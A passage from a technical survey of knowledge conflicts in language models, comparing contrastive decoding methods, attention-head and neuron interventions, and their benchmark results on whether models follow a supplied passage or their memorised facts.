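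CAD was designed for questions on which the passage's answer still trails at τ = 1. In the earlier example about Argentina's World Cup wins, "two" still led "three" with the document, and τ* was 1.2. Because "two" leads in both distributions, it also leads in any interpolation between them, so only extrapolation can produce "three". Many NQ-Swap questions were probably of this kind for LLaMA-30B, which rarely gave the passage's answer under ordinary decoding.

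In the AdaCAD experiments by Wang and colleagues, CAD raised Llama-3-8B's score on NQ-Swap by 30 points, but lowered it from 44.6% to 36.0% on Natural Questions and from 85.7% to 40.2% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with supporting documents. The researchers also give an example of over-generation, in which a model using CAD was asked how many steps the CN Tower has and wrote two sentences about people who had climbed it. The loss on Natural Questions was about half the size of the one Jiang and colleagues measured with the same model, so the size of the loss also depends on the experimental set-up.

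Format is only part of the explanation. In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) scored a short answer extracted from each reply, which removes most of the penalty for length. They picked questions that a model answered correctly and confidently without a passage, then added a passage that either restated the answer or mentioned a tempting wrong one. Contrastive methods still lost many right answers when the passage mentioned a wrong answer, and they could also fail when the passage was right. For the question of who played Dumbledore after the first actor died, the passage named Michael Gambon. Ordinary decoding gave his name, but CAD, AdaCAD and CoCoA all answered "Richard Harris", the first actor.

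Tao and Agrawal's own method compares the model's output distributions with and without the passage. If the two nearly agree and the model is confident without the passage, the method uses the output without it. Otherwise, it decodes normally with the passage if the model is confident with it, and uses contrastive decoding if not. They conclude that contrast is rarely needed, but their choice of questions partly guarantees this. Their test of whether a method uses helpful passages includes only questions that ordinary decoding with the passage got right. Like the correction questions in TriState-Bench, it leaves out the cases CAD was built for. The method also does not protect against a persuasive false passage, because such a passage makes the two distributions differ, which prevents the method from returning to the model's memory.

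Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, also extracted short answers from long replies and found both a gain and a loss. Their benchmark, GRACE, keeps each question fixed and changes only the facts supplied with it, which are drawn from the database Wikidata. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer counts as zero. When the supplied facts were right, AdaCAD raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 55.7 to 66.8, the highest of any method they tested. So contrastive decoding can still help a recent model when long replies aren't penalized.

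The same methods did serious harm when the context contained wrong facts. On 267 questions that the model could answer correctly from memory, it gave a wrong answer 19.9% of the time under ordinary decoding, 47.9% under CAD and 69.7% under AdaCAD. The share of right answers stayed between 11% and 13% under all three. Under ordinary decoding the model mostly declined to answer, and CAD and AdaCAD turned many of those refusals into false statements. These results show the harm more clearly than the resistance scores in TriState-Bench, where the model gave so few right answers under ordinary decoding that the scores had little room to fall.

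### Methods that can move back towards memory

A method that can set τ below 1 could in principle protect a correct memory. Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs. Context*, built one called CK-PLUG, which lets the user choose the direction. At each token it compares the entropy of the two distributions. If the context has made the model less certain, CK-PLUG treats the token as a possible conflict and scores the candidates by

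w · log p_mem(y) + (1 − w) · [ log p_ctx(y) − log p_mem(y) ]

where the user sets w between 0 and 1. When the model always picks the top-scoring token, this is equivalent to the power family with τ = (1 − w)/w. Memory alone decides at w = 1, ordinary decoding returns at w = ½, and as w approaches 0, τ grows without limit.

Changing w greatly affects how often the model answers from memory. Bi and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on questions with altered passages, using Longpre and colleagues' memorisation ratio to measure how often the model gave the memorised answer instead of the passage's. The ratio was 43.5% under ordinary decoding, 9.9% at w = 0 and 71.9% at w = 1. Restricting the change to suspected conflicts was essential, because applying it to every token at w = 0 cut the share of replies containing either answer from 83.7% to 53.8%.

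They say the text stays fluent, but one of their examples at w = 0 mentions "The Dynastyczal capital Montreal" and the "Haburg Monarchy". CK-PLUG restricts the candidates, but it admits those with the largest ratio of p_ctx to p_mem, which can include the tokens that degrade the text.

CK-PLUG also has an automatic mode, which sets w from the entropy without the context, H_mem, and the entropy with it, H_ctx. In the power family, this gives τ = H_mem/H_ctx. Since the method intervenes only when H_ctx is larger than H_mem, the automatic mode can only shift predictions towards memory. On six tasks with ordinary retrieved documents, it changed most scores by less than two points. The largest gain was for Llama-2-7B on a fact-checking task, from 66.2% to 72.6%.

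Jiang and colleagues wanted a method that chooses the direction for itself. Their Adaptive Regime Routing (ARR) compares the probability of the top token in each distribution, as a measure of confidence. With s for the same divergence that AdaCAD uses, the rule at each token is

τ = 1 + s if the top token is more probable with the context

τ = 1 − s otherwise

The first case is the same as AdaCAD. The second moves towards memory, and moves further the more the distributions differ.

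ARR scored 33.25% on resistance questions with Llama-3-8B, 22.50% with Mistral-7B, 17.00% with Llama-2-13B and 15.75% with Qwen2.5-7B. These are large gains over ordinary decoding, but they recover only roughly a fifth to a third of what the same models answered correctly with no passage. On correction questions, ARR raised Llama-3-8B's score from 59.5% to 75.0% and lowered the other three models' scores by two to four points. The chat version of Llama-2-13B lost more on correction, dropping 17.8 points while gaining 10.5 on resistance.

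The case for extrapolating in ARR is weak given the researchers' own results. They say that correction questions need a τ above 1, but they also prove that the answer to such questions flips at a τ between 0 and 1, and scores in their measurements peak around τ = 1 and then fall.

ARR also fails on the problem that CAD was meant to solve. In the Argentina example, the top token is "two" in both distributions, with a probability of 0.95 without the document and 0.62 with it. Because of this drop, ARR shifts towards memory, setting τ to 0.87 and lowering the probability of "three" from 0.38 to 0.30. The same shift occurs whenever a document makes a memorised answer less probable but leaves it as the top token.

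### Confidence and truth

The methods use different quantities to set τ, but they calculate them from the same two distributions. Neither distribution includes a check of whether the passage is accurate.

AdaCAD's divergence stays the same if the two distributions are swapped, so it can't by itself indicate which source is right. When Pham Van and Tran supplied wrong facts, AdaCAD's strength at the first token of the answer averaged 0.375 if the model's own answer was right and 0.367 if it was wrong. The strength does contain a little information about the context, because for the same question it averaged 0.069 higher with wrong facts than with right ones. But a higher strength shifts the output further towards the context, which is the wrong adjustment when the context is wrong.

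Unlike divergence, confidence has a direction, and Jiang and colleagues found that it better separated correction questions from resistance questions. Their calibration probably made the task easier. For a question to enter the resistance set, the model had to keep giving the remembered answer across three phrasings and repeated sampling, so it was bound to be fairly confident. The correction set required only that the model keep missing the right answer, which includes facts about which it had no settled belief. If a model confidently remembers last season's champions and then reads a correct report of this season's, ARR could treat this as a resistance case.

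False passages can also make a model more confident. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, used GPT-4.1 mini to write misleading passages for questions from two standard sets and tested three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. On questions that a model mostly got right without a passage and mostly wrong with a misleading one, the misleading passage tended to lower the model's measured uncertainty. Their measure depends on the absolute size of the logits, which has no effect on the probabilities, so the result may not apply exactly to the measures in ARR and CK-PLUG. If it does, CK-PLUG would miss many of the worst cases, since it intervenes only when the context has made the model less certain. On GRACE, CK-PLUG scored 11.4 overall with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared with 27.5 for ordinary decoding.

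Pham Van and Tran argue that a decoder needs separate evidence of how reliable the model's memory is and an estimate of how often the context is right, and that these methods have neither. Their system has the model write down what it knows, uses a small trained network to rate how reliable each statement is, and takes the estimate for the context from the user. On the 267 questions where the context was wrong and the model's memory was correct, it answered 32.2% correctly and 16.5% wrongly. It scored 35.0 on all of GRACE with the same Llama model. For the comparison across different mixes of right and wrong contexts, the researchers gave it the true share of right ones, which someone using it on real documents would have to estimate.

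## Can scaling or removing a few attention heads decide which source wins?

Contrastive decoding adjusts a model's output after its layers have combined memory and context. Changing attention heads lets us intervene earlier, since both the memorised answer and the context's answer may reach the end of the prompt through them. If one head mainly brings in "Warsaw" and another mainly brings in "London", changing the strength of either head could change the answer. This would need one run of the model per token, whereas context-aware decoding (CAD) needs two.

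### Head attribution

Yu and colleagues looked for such heads with head attribution, which measures how far each head's output directly favours one answer over another.

Researchers call the information that a head copies from each earlier token a value vector. The layer joins the weighted mixes from all its heads into one long vector and multiplies that by an output matrix. Cutting the matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's vector by its own block and adding up the products gives the same result. Each head therefore makes its own addition to the residual stream:

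a = r · W

where r is the head's vector and W is its block of the matrix.

The unembedding matrix contains one vector, u, for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of u with the final residual stream gives the token's logit. Because the residual stream is a sum of everything the layers have added to it, the dot product of u with a alone gives the head's share of that logit. The attribution score is the difference between the head's shares for the two answers:

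Δ = a · u(Warsaw) − a · u(London)

A positive score means that the head favours the memorised answer. Pythia-1.4b has 24 layers of 16 heads, so each prompt produces 384 scores.

The scores measure only a head's direct effect on the logits. They leave out the normalisation that the model applies just before the unembedding and the way later layers respond to the head's output. They also don't distinguish a head that raises "Warsaw" from one that lowers "London". A head with a high score is therefore only a candidate, and researchers have to change the head to find out whether the answer depends on it.

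### One memory head in Pythia-1.4b

Yu and colleagues paired 248 countries with one another's capitals to make 62,992 prompts like the one about Poland and London. They had the GPT-2 models and Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters write a sentence in reply to each prompt, then checked whether it named the country's actual capital or the one stated in the prompt.

They first asked which facts resist a false statement, and counted how often each country and city appears in the Pile, the 210 million documents used to train Pythia. The more often a country appeared, the more often the models gave its real capital. A common false capital such as Beijing was also less likely to displace the memorised answer than a rare one such as Palikir. Fouilhé and colleagues, who repeated these tests but not the experiments on heads, found the effect of country frequency in only 17 of their 31 models,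 and no sign of it in Qwen3-14B or Qwen3-32B. They had to estimate frequencies from general word counts. They suggest that models trained on far more data may store even rare facts firmly.

To find the heads, Yu and colleagues sampled 100 prompts on which a model gave the context's answer and 100 on which it gave the memorised one. The scores varied between prompts, but some heads consistently favoured one source. They multiplied these heads' value vectors by a factor α, tried different values of α on the same 200 prompts, and kept the head and factor with the strongest effect. In Pythia-1.4b the best memory head was head 7 in layer 15, or 15.7 for short.

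On the full set of prompts, Pythia-1.4b originally gave the context's answer 26% of the time and the memorised one 43%. With head 15.7 multiplied by −0.7, it gave the context's answer 86.2% of the time and the memorised one 4%. (The paper's abstract gives 88% instead of 86.2%, and an appendix gives the factor as −1.5.) Frequency also stopped affecting the results, so the edit worked as well for well-known countries as for obscure ones.

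A negative factor does more than remove a head, because it reverses the head's contribution. If the memorised answer leads by L logits, scaling a head by α changes the lead, through the direct route, to

L + (α − 1) · Δ

Suppose "Warsaw" leads "London" by 3 logits and the head contributes 2 of them. Removing the head (α = 0) cuts the lead to 1, and the model still answers "Warsaw". At α = −0.7, the head contributes 1.4 logits towards "London", which puts "London" ahead by 0.4. The result for head 15.7 therefore shows that reversing one head can produce the context's answer, but not that the head's normal contribution was all that kept the memorised answer ahead. The memory heads in Pythia-2.8b and GPT-2 XL were scaled by even larger negative factors, −2.8 and −6.8.

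Roughly 21 points of the 60-point gain came from a drop in replies that named neither city, not from overriding memory. Such replies fell from about 31% before the edit to about 10% after it. Before the edit, most of them just repeated the country's name, as in "Antigua and Barbuda is the capital of Antigua and Barbuda".

The edit also changed how the model phrased its replies. The number of replies beginning with "The capital of" and the country's name rose from 7,961 to 57,440, and 92% of those gave the context's city. So nearly all the replies that gave the context's city copied the sentence in the prompt. Yu and colleagues suggest that weakening the memory head makes the model attend more to the prompt and copy it, but they did not test this.

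A small change to the prompt can have as large an effect. When Fouilhé and colleagues stated the false capital twice instead of once, every Pythia model favoured it over the real one in 85% to 97% of cases.

Yu and colleagues had much less success with their other edits. Multiplying the output of an in-context head by 10 raised the share of context answers by only 12 percentage points, and it did little when the false capital was a well-known city. Promoting the memorised answer was even harder. Strengthening the memory head raised the share of memorised answers from 43% to about 50%, and reversing the in-context head also had little effect. The researchers suggest that changing attention alone may not be enough here, because feed-forward layers store much of a model's factual knowledge.

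The effect did not extend to other kinds of fact. The researchers applied the same heads and factors to CounterFact, using questions the model answered correctly without a false statement in the prompt. One prompt states that Google developed the Apple A5 chip and asks who created it. The edits lowered the shares of both memorised and context answers and raised the share that matched neither.

An analysis of the head's weights suggests a reason. Yu and colleagues broke the weights down into the main directions in which the head can write to the residual stream, then used the unembedding matrix to find the words closest to each direction. Many of the words for head 15.7 were geographical, with "Italy" and "Naples" in one group and "Greece" and "Athens" in another. They concluded that the head handles geography rather than truth in general. But another memory head in the same model, 11.11,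 had similar effects on the capitals prompts, and the words closest to its directions had no clear theme.

### Heads that suppress the context's answer

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, found that attention heads can support a memorised fact without retrieving it. They made 10,000 prompts from CounterFact in the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", using only facts that the model completed correctly without the false statement. GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) gave the prompt's answer ("Google") a higher probability than the memorised one ("Apple") in 96% of prompts, and Pythia-6.9B did so in about 70%.

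The researchers used a technique they call logit inspection, which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at each layer and to the output of each attention step, feed-forward step and head. The context's answer scored higher than the memorized one only after the fifth of GPT-2's 12 layers, and attention contributed more to its lead than the feed-forward steps did. Two heads in the last two layers, 10.7 and 11.10, accounted for about 70% of the total contribution favoring the memorized answer.

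These two heads attended mainly to "Google" and lowered its logit by more than any other head in the network. Their contribution to the memorised answer, "Apple", was below the average for their layers. "Apple" therefore gained mostly because the heads suppressed "Google", rather than because they attended to "iPhone" and raised the logit of "Apple" directly.

Ortu and colleagues then strengthened this effect. In each of the two heads, they multiplied the attention weight from the final position to the context's answer by 5, leaving the other weights unchanged. They did the same in three heads of Pythia-6.9B. The memorised word then beat the context's word on 50% of prompts in both models, up from 4% in GPT-2 and 30% in Pythia. The researchers suggest that they promoted memory more successfully than Yu and colleagues because their prompts covered more topics, which led them to more specialised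 heads, and because their edit was narrower.

This edit favours the memorised answer, so a user who wants the model to follow a premise would instead weaken or remove the same heads. Removing both from GPT-2 cut the share of memorised answers from 4.13% to 0.65%, but GPT-2 already followed the context so often that there was little room for improvement. Pythia-6.9B would have been a better test because it still preferred the memorised word on 30% of prompts.

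Suppression could also explain the result for head 15.7. If that head normally lowers the logit of a city it reads in the prompt, reversing it would raise that logit, which would fit the copied sentences. The geographical words in its weights are compatible with this, because the method Yu and colleagues used to find the directions doesn't fix their sign. The method shows that the head's output relates to places, but not whether the head promotes or suppresses their names.

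### Path patching and PH3

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, removed more heads. They first traced how the two answers reach the final position in GPT-2 XL by blocking attention to one part of the prompt at a time. When the model was giving the memorised answer, blocking attention to the false capital in the middle and late layers made the memorised answer more probable, while blocking attention to the country's name in the same sentence made it less probable. So attention carries the prompt's answer from the false capital and the memorised answer from the country's name.

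Their method, PH3, scores every head by path patching, which tests the effect of one head at a time. To find heads that work against the context's answer, it runs the model three times:

1. The model reads the original prompt ("The capital of Poland is London", followed by the question), and the method records the output of every head.
2. The model reads a corrupted prompt, in which a marker for an unknown word replaces "London", and the method records the outputs again.
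3. The model reads the original prompt once more. All heads keep their outputs from the first run except the one under test, which gets its output from the second run.

The score is the amount by which this swap reduces the lead of the context's answer:

S = [p(London) − p(Warsaw)] in run 1 − [p(London) − p(Warsaw)] in run 3

A positive score means the head helps "London" when it can read the word, and a negative score means it works against "London". To make the model follow the context, PH3 removes the heads with the lowest scores by setting their outputs to zero. The researchers chose how many to remove by testing several percentages on 200 examples, and 5% usually worked best. In GPT-2 XL, that is 60 of the 1,200 heads, whereas Yu and colleagues reversed only one.

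Jin and colleagues attribute knowledge conflicts to competition between memory heads, which recall the memorized fact, and context heads, which retrieve the answer from the prompt. But their scoring rule probably selects something narrower than memory heads. The corrupted prompt still contains "Poland", so a head that retrieves "Warsaw" from "Poland" should behave much the same in both prompts and score near zero. The lowest scores go to heads that respond to "London" by making it a less likely answer, as the two heads in GPT-2 small did with "Google".

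The method uses a second score to favour memory. The corrupted prompt now hides the country in both the statement and the question, and the score measures each head's effect on the lead of "Warsaw". The method then removes the lowest-scoring heads, which use the country's name to find "London".

### What removing the heads achieved

Jin and colleagues tested PH3 on eight models with between 1.3 and 13 billion parameters, including GPT-J and LLaMA-2. They compared it with CAD, with a plain instruction to use the context or to use memory, and with removing heads chosen by a simpler score based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each head. These are the average percentages for the eight models on questions about capitals:

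| Method | Context's answer, when aiming for context | Memorised answer, when aiming for memory |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 50.3 | 49.7 |
| Instruction | 85.3 | 20.8 |
| CAD | 77.7 | – |
| Heads chosen by gradient | 55.5 | 72.1 |
| PH3 | 88.8 | 93.7 |
| PH3 with instruction | 98.4 | – |

PH3 raised the context-following rate by 38.5 points, but the instruction alone raised it by 35. PH3 had a clearer advantage in promoting memory. There the instruction had the opposite effect, perhaps because these models weren't trained to follow instructions, and CAD is designed only to favour the context. The comparison with gradients also suggests that the effect depends on which heads are removed.

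The researchers scored the heads only on the capitals prompts, but the results often carried over when they removed the same heads on other questions. When they rewrote the one-sentence false statement as a longer document, LLaMA-2-7B gave the context's answer only 4% of the time. PH3 raised this to 73.4%, while the instruction did not help. In other cases, removing the heads suppressed the memorised answers without making the model follow the context. On questions about which continent a country is in, removing the heads cut OPT-1.3B's memorised answers from 19.2% to 1.6%, but the context's answers also fell, from 80.8% to 44.1%. More than half of the replies then matched neither answer.

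The new questions Jin and colleagues used were all about geography (official languages, the countries of cities and the continents of countries), so they are limited evidence for the conclusion that the memory and context heads are universal. Head 15.7 failed on the more varied topics in CounterFact, and PH3 was not tested on a similar range.

On 1,000 items from Natural Questions, each with five retrieved passages, PH3 raised the share of correct answers from 50.6% to 55.4%, averaged over three models, and to 56.8% with the instruction added. The instruction alone reached 53.0%, and CAD scored slightly below ordinary decoding. PH3's gains here are modest compared with those on capitals, but many of these passages may not have contradicted the models' memory.

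These edits give causal evidence, which attribution scores alone could not, that certain heads affect which source wins, at least in older models of up to 13 billion parameters and for facts that take a word or two to state. They don't establish that each head has a fixed role, and Li and colleagues later found that heads can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly. They also don't show that the same heads matter when a model has to reason from a premise, because Jin and colleagues used simple recall to keep reasoning out of their experiments. The effect also appears weaker in newer models. When Lou and colleagues applied PH3 to four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it raised context-following on NQ-Swap by only 1.7 to 14.8 points.

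### Effects on other abilities

Neither Yu and colleagues nor Jin and colleagues measured how their edits affected unrelated tasks. Yu and colleagues noticed no substantial change in text quality, but they looked only at sentences about capitals. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the heads they removed may have other functions, such as tracking connections across a long text.

Some of their own results hint at damage. The replies sometimes matched neither answer, and on Natural Questions, removing 5% of the heads instead of 3% cut the average gain from 4.8 points to 2.6.

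More general work on removing heads suggests that the damage depends heavily on which heads are removed. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), removing heads at random from GPT-2 XL raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next token, from 10.08 to 146.82. Removing heads that a test had identified as redundant did not cause such harm. PH3 selects heads for their effect on two competing answers, without checking whether the model needs them for anything else.

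In the same experiments, models repeated less of their training text word for word as they lost more heads, and removing random heads sometimes reduced this repetition more than removing targeted ones. Reciting a passage is different from recalling a fact such as a country's capital, but the result suggests that a drop in memorised output is weak evidence that the removed heads specialised in memory. Jin and colleagues did not include randomly chosen heads in their comparison, so it is unclear how much of the drop in memorised answers would have followed from removing any 5% of the heads.

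## Are there separate components for memory and for context?

Jin and colleagues explained knowledge conflicts as a competition between memory heads and context heads. If that is right, the same heads should matter when the prompt's wording or subject changes, and newer models should have similar heads. Ortu and colleagues had traced the competition in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B to a few heads that suppress the context's answer. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) tested these predictions by repeating Ortu and colleagues' experiments.

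### Repeating the head experiments

Ortu and colleagues had meant to use only facts that each model completed correctly without a false statement, but GPT-2's top prediction was right on 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts, and Pythia's on 9,137. After refiltering the prompts, Dotsinski and colleagues reproduced the main findings in both models. Strengthening the same two GPT-2 heads' attention to the context's answer raised the share of memorised answers from 5% to 46%.

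They then tried Llama 3.1 8B, where the pattern was much weaker. Only one head, 27.20, strongly favoured the context's answer, and support for the memorised answer came from many heads. Switching off head 27.20, or boosting the two strongest memory heads, raised the share of memorised answers only from 15% to 22%. Ortu and colleagues got a much larger gain in Pythia-6.9B, which is nearly the same size.

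Changing the prompt had as large an effect as changing the heads. The original "Redefine" prompts repeat a sentence almost word for word, which encourages copying. With the second sentence rewritten as a question, GPT-2 gave the memorised answer 50% of the time without any edit to the heads, though on a somewhat different set of facts. Editing the two heads as well cut context-based answers from 50% to 4%, but memorised answers rose only to 64%, and about a third of the replies matched neither. The opening word also mattered. After the edit, GPT-2 gave the memorised answer on 50% of prompts beginning with "Validate" and 31% of those beginning with "Review".

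The results also depended on the subject. The edit made the memorised answer the more common one only in the vehicle, computer and telecommunications categories. More than half of the GPT-2 prompts were about vehicles or computers, and most of these asked who made a product whose name includes the maker's name, such as the Honda Aviator.

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, measured how much these giveaways matter. The memorised answer was part of the subject's name in 62% of the GPT-2 prompts and 29% of the Pythia prompts. When the attention in GPT-2's two heads was multiplied by 10, the model gave the memorised answer on 71% of prompts with a giveaway and 23% of those without one. So in much of the GPT-2 experiment, both answers were in the prompt, and the model could produce "Honda" by copying it from the product's name. Pythia depended less on giveaways.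 On prompts without them, the edit still raised its share of memorised answers from about 30% to about 40%.

The same researchers tested whether the heads suppress only false statements or copying in general. They replaced each false statement with the true one, so that the prompt stated the fact and then asked for it. If the heads acted only on falsehoods, strengthening them should have done no harm, but GPT-2's accuracy fell below 90% when their attention was multiplied by 5 and below 70% when it was multiplied by 10. Pythia's accuracy also fell below 70% at the higher setting, and most of its wrong answers were "the" or "also". The heads therefore seem to suppress copying whether or not the copied word is true. Strengthening random GPT-2 heads in the same layers by up to 10 times left most answers unchanged, so the effect was specific to the heads being tested.

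### Heads that change sides

Li and colleagues found a more direct problem with the division into memory heads and context heads. They compared the three versions of ParaConflict's capitals questions (no false statement, a false sentence or a false paragraph) in Gemma-2B, a small Google model.

They first removed the whole attention or feed-forward step of one layer at a time. Nearly every removal made the memorised answer less probable when there was no false statement, and more probable with the false paragraph. Only six attention steps and one feed-forward step raised the probability of the memorised answer in all three versions.

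This test is weaker than it looks, because almost any damage to the model might have produced the same pattern. The researchers kept only capitals that the model knew, so without a false statement the probability of the right answer started high, and damage could only reduce it. With the paragraph, it started at about 0.03 and could hardly fall further.

Their results for single heads are more convincing. They took the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the context's answer in the one-sentence version, which would make them memory heads in Jin and colleagues' terms. Removing head 9.3 raised that probability by 0.13 with the sentence but lowered it by 0.17 with the paragraph. The effect of removing head 13.5 also reversed, from +0.11 to −0.13, while the effects of removing the other two kept their direction. The two versions differ in persuasiveness and also in how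 they end, with a question in the paragraph version and a repeated sentence in the sentence version. Either difference could have caused the reversals.

Campregher and colleagues found similar heads in Pythia-6.9B when they sorted prompts by type of answer. Head 24.5 favoured the context when the answer was a place and memory when it was a language. Its average over all prompts was close to zero, so a search based on averages would have missed it.

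Li and colleagues conclude that influential heads often carry both memory and context, and that which one a head promotes depends on the input. They call this superposition. It would explain why removing several heads together can help less than expected. In the paragraph version, removing the single best head raised the probability of the memorised answer from 0.03 to 0.12, and removing the best three raised it to 0.24. Removing the best ten raised it only to 0.14, although each of the ten had helped when removed alone.

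### Choosing heads and running the model twice

Their method, JuICE (short for "Just Run Twice"), tries to allow for both problems. To find reliable heads, it takes four example questions in every version of the conflict. It scales each head's output up and down by several factors and records how much the probability of the desired answer changes. It discards any head that lowers this probability, on balance, in any version. From the rest, it selects the heads with the highest total scores, 5 in small models and 10 in larger ones, separately for heads that help when strengthened and heads that help when weakened.

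To answer a question, the model then runs twice. The first run is unedited, and JuICE saves the outputs of the chosen heads. In the second run, it adds a multiple of each saved output to the same head's new output:

H ← H + β · H_saved

Here β is positive for heads that help when strengthened and negative for heads that help when weakened. The researchers chose its values on a validation set.

The first run matters because editing an early head changes the input to later heads. Suppose heads A and B each make the desired answer less likely, and A comes first. Once A is weakened, B may start to make the answer more likely. Scaling down B's current output would then remove that benefit. JuICE instead subtracts B's output from the unedited run, where the researchers had found it harmful, and leaves B's new response in place.

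The table gives accuracy in percent before and after applying JuICE to make models follow the context. The last four columns are the parts of MemoTrap.

| Model | NQ-Swap | Hate speech endings | History of science | Proverb endings | Proverb translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 38.7 → 58.4 | 70.7 → 84.1 | 29.9 → 47.0 | 26.5 → 74.6 | 59.0 → 66.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 24.5 → 49.5 | 57.3 → 93.9 | 13.3 → 50.2 | 26.6 → 77.1 | 52.8 → 62.6 |
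| Llama-3-8B | 18.5 → 35.3 | 51.2 → 78.4 | 72.9 → 74.2 | 24.5 → 75.4 | 50.1 → 70.7 |
| OLMo-7B | 17.1 → 27.4 | 59.8 → 86.6 | 38.0 → 48.6 | 25.0 → 63.0 | 50.8 → 56.9 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 24.8 → 30.1 | 89.0 → 89.0 | 53.1 → 54.1 | 32.3 → 44.8 | 42.2 → 43.1 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 10.4 → 13.0 | 69.5 → 78.0 | 36.1 → 41.3 | 32.3 → 64.0 | 52.8 → 53.1 |

Most models gained the most on proverb endings, but the four examples used to choose the heads also came from that task. Gains on NQ-Swap, whose questions look quite different, were smaller, at 2.6 to 25 points.

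JuICE was more effective in the other direction. Using attention heads chosen only on facts about capitals, it raised Llama-3-8B's average accuracy across the six kinds of fact in ParaConflict from 11.0% to 84.2% when the prompt contained a false sentence, and from 0.4% to 84.7% when it contained a false paragraph. The same model scored 78.7% with no false statement, so the edit cancelled nearly all of the context's effect. When the researchers reworded the prompts, both scores with the edit dropped to about 71%.

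JuICE reached 73.4% against false paragraphs on Gemma-2B, while a version with the same heads but one run instead of two reached 52.7%. When the aim was to follow the context, the second run added 18 points to the average for Llama-2-7B but less than 2 for OLMo and Phi-2. These differences suggest that heads interfere with each other more in some models than in others.

### A two-layer model of the conflict

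Li and colleagues also studied a model simple enough to prove things about. It has two layers with one attention head each and no feed-forward steps. The vectors that represent different words are almost at right angles, so they don't interfere with each other. The model must learn two tasks. In factual recall, a subject such as "Poland" appears among unrelated words, and the model must produce the stored answer. In the copying task, a trigger word appears twice, and the model must repeat the word that followed it the first time.

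The researchers construct weights that solve both tasks. The first head attaches to each position information about the word before it. The second head then looks for two things, the word that followed the trigger and the subject of a known fact, and turns whichever it finds into an answer. A conflict arises when a prompt contains both. Let C₁ and C₂ set how strongly the second head attends to the word to be copied and to the subject, and let C₃ and C₄ set how strongly it converts each into an answer. In a prompt of T words the two logits are approximately

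context: C₃ · exp(C₁) / Z

memory: C₄ · exp(C₂) / Z

with Z = exp(C₁) + exp(C₂) + T − 2. The model gives the memorised answer if exp(C₁) · C₃ < exp(C₂) · C₄, and the copied word otherwise.

Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, can produce such a second head from weights of zero, according to a proof that assumes that the first head already works perfectly, that the word vectors are exactly at right angles, and that attention is linear, without the usual softmax. Another proof shows that the second run has an advantage when the model would normally answer with the copied word. Deleting both heads in one run leaves the model guessing at random. If JuICE instead subtracts the outputs saved from the first run, the second head can no longer find the word to copy but still finds the subject, and the memorised answer ranks first.

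The proof shows that ordinary training can create a head that draws on both memory and context. It is weaker evidence about whether large models have many such heads, because the small model has only one head in the layer that retrieves answers, so that head has to do both jobs. A model with 32 heads in every layer could divide the work among them.

### Neurons that respond to the context

The feed-forward layers may also help settle the conflict. Each computes several thousand intermediate values, called neurons, which determine what the layer adds to the residual stream. *IRCAN* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) looked for neurons that help a model use the context.

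For each neuron they recorded its value without the context, v₀, and with it, v_c. They then ran the model with the context and moved the neuron from v₀ to v_c in 20 small steps, tracking how the probability P of the context's answer responded. The neuron's score is

(v_c − v₀) · ∫₀¹ (∂P/∂v) dt, with the derivative taken at v = v₀ + t · (v_c − v₀)

A neuron scores high if the change that the context causes in it makes the context's answer more probable. IRCAN lists the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each example, selects the 1 to 16 that appear on the most lists, and multiplies their weights by a factor between 2 and 20. It uses the same neurons for every question, so once it has found them, it needs only one run of the model per token, unlike JuICE and CAD.

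On MemoTrap, IRCAN raised accuracy from 24.5% to 56.1% for LLaMA-2-7B, from 20.3% to 47.8% for LLaMA-3-8B and from 27.1% to 52.2% for LLaMA-2-13B. Gemma-2B gained only 1.5 points. Adding CAD raised LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy to 61.8%. Strengthening the same number of random neurons made almost no difference, which is good evidence that IRCAN's scores identify neurons that affect the models' answers to these prompts.

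The effect was less reliable on multiple-choice questions, where the context was ChatGPT's explanation of why a wrong option was right. These questions require the model to interpret the context rather than just copy a word from it. On one of the two sets, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's agreement with the explanation rose from 55.0% to 76.1%, but LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct's rose only from 57.4% to 57.9%. Shi, Jin and colleagues suggest that errors in the explanations made it hard to identify the right neurons in stronger models.

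The neurons that IRCAN strengthens, which raise the probability of the context's answer in a proverb, evidently do more than settle conflicts between context and memory. The IRCAN paper reports that the method rarely affects general ability, and most models' benchmark scores hardly changed. But on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, LLaMA-3-8B's score fell from 50.7% to 36.9%, and LLaMA-2-13B's fell from 23.1% to 12.4%.

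### Layers that lower the context's answer

IRCAN strengthens feed-forward neurons that support the context. Ma, Zhang and Nie (2026), in *CoRect*, instead look for feed-forward layers that work against it. They applied the unembedding matrix at every layer to 500 conflict cases from Natural Questions. In 282 of them, the correct answer from the context ranked first at some layer but was not the model's final answer. It lost first place in the middle layers or later in 154 of these cases, and only at the last layer in the other 128. The researchers call this parametric suppression and argue that certain feed-forward layers overwrite the context's answer with a memorised one.

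The count supports part of this explanation. It goes further than the evidence from CAD because here the context's answer was ahead at some point inside the model. But the count does not identify memory as the cause. In the researchers' example, the question is how many episodes there were in season 5 of a television series, and the model's wrong answer is "5", which it may have copied from the question. The researchers also don't report how often a wrong answer leads at first and then loses when the model gets the question right, which would show whether such reversals are specific to conflicts.

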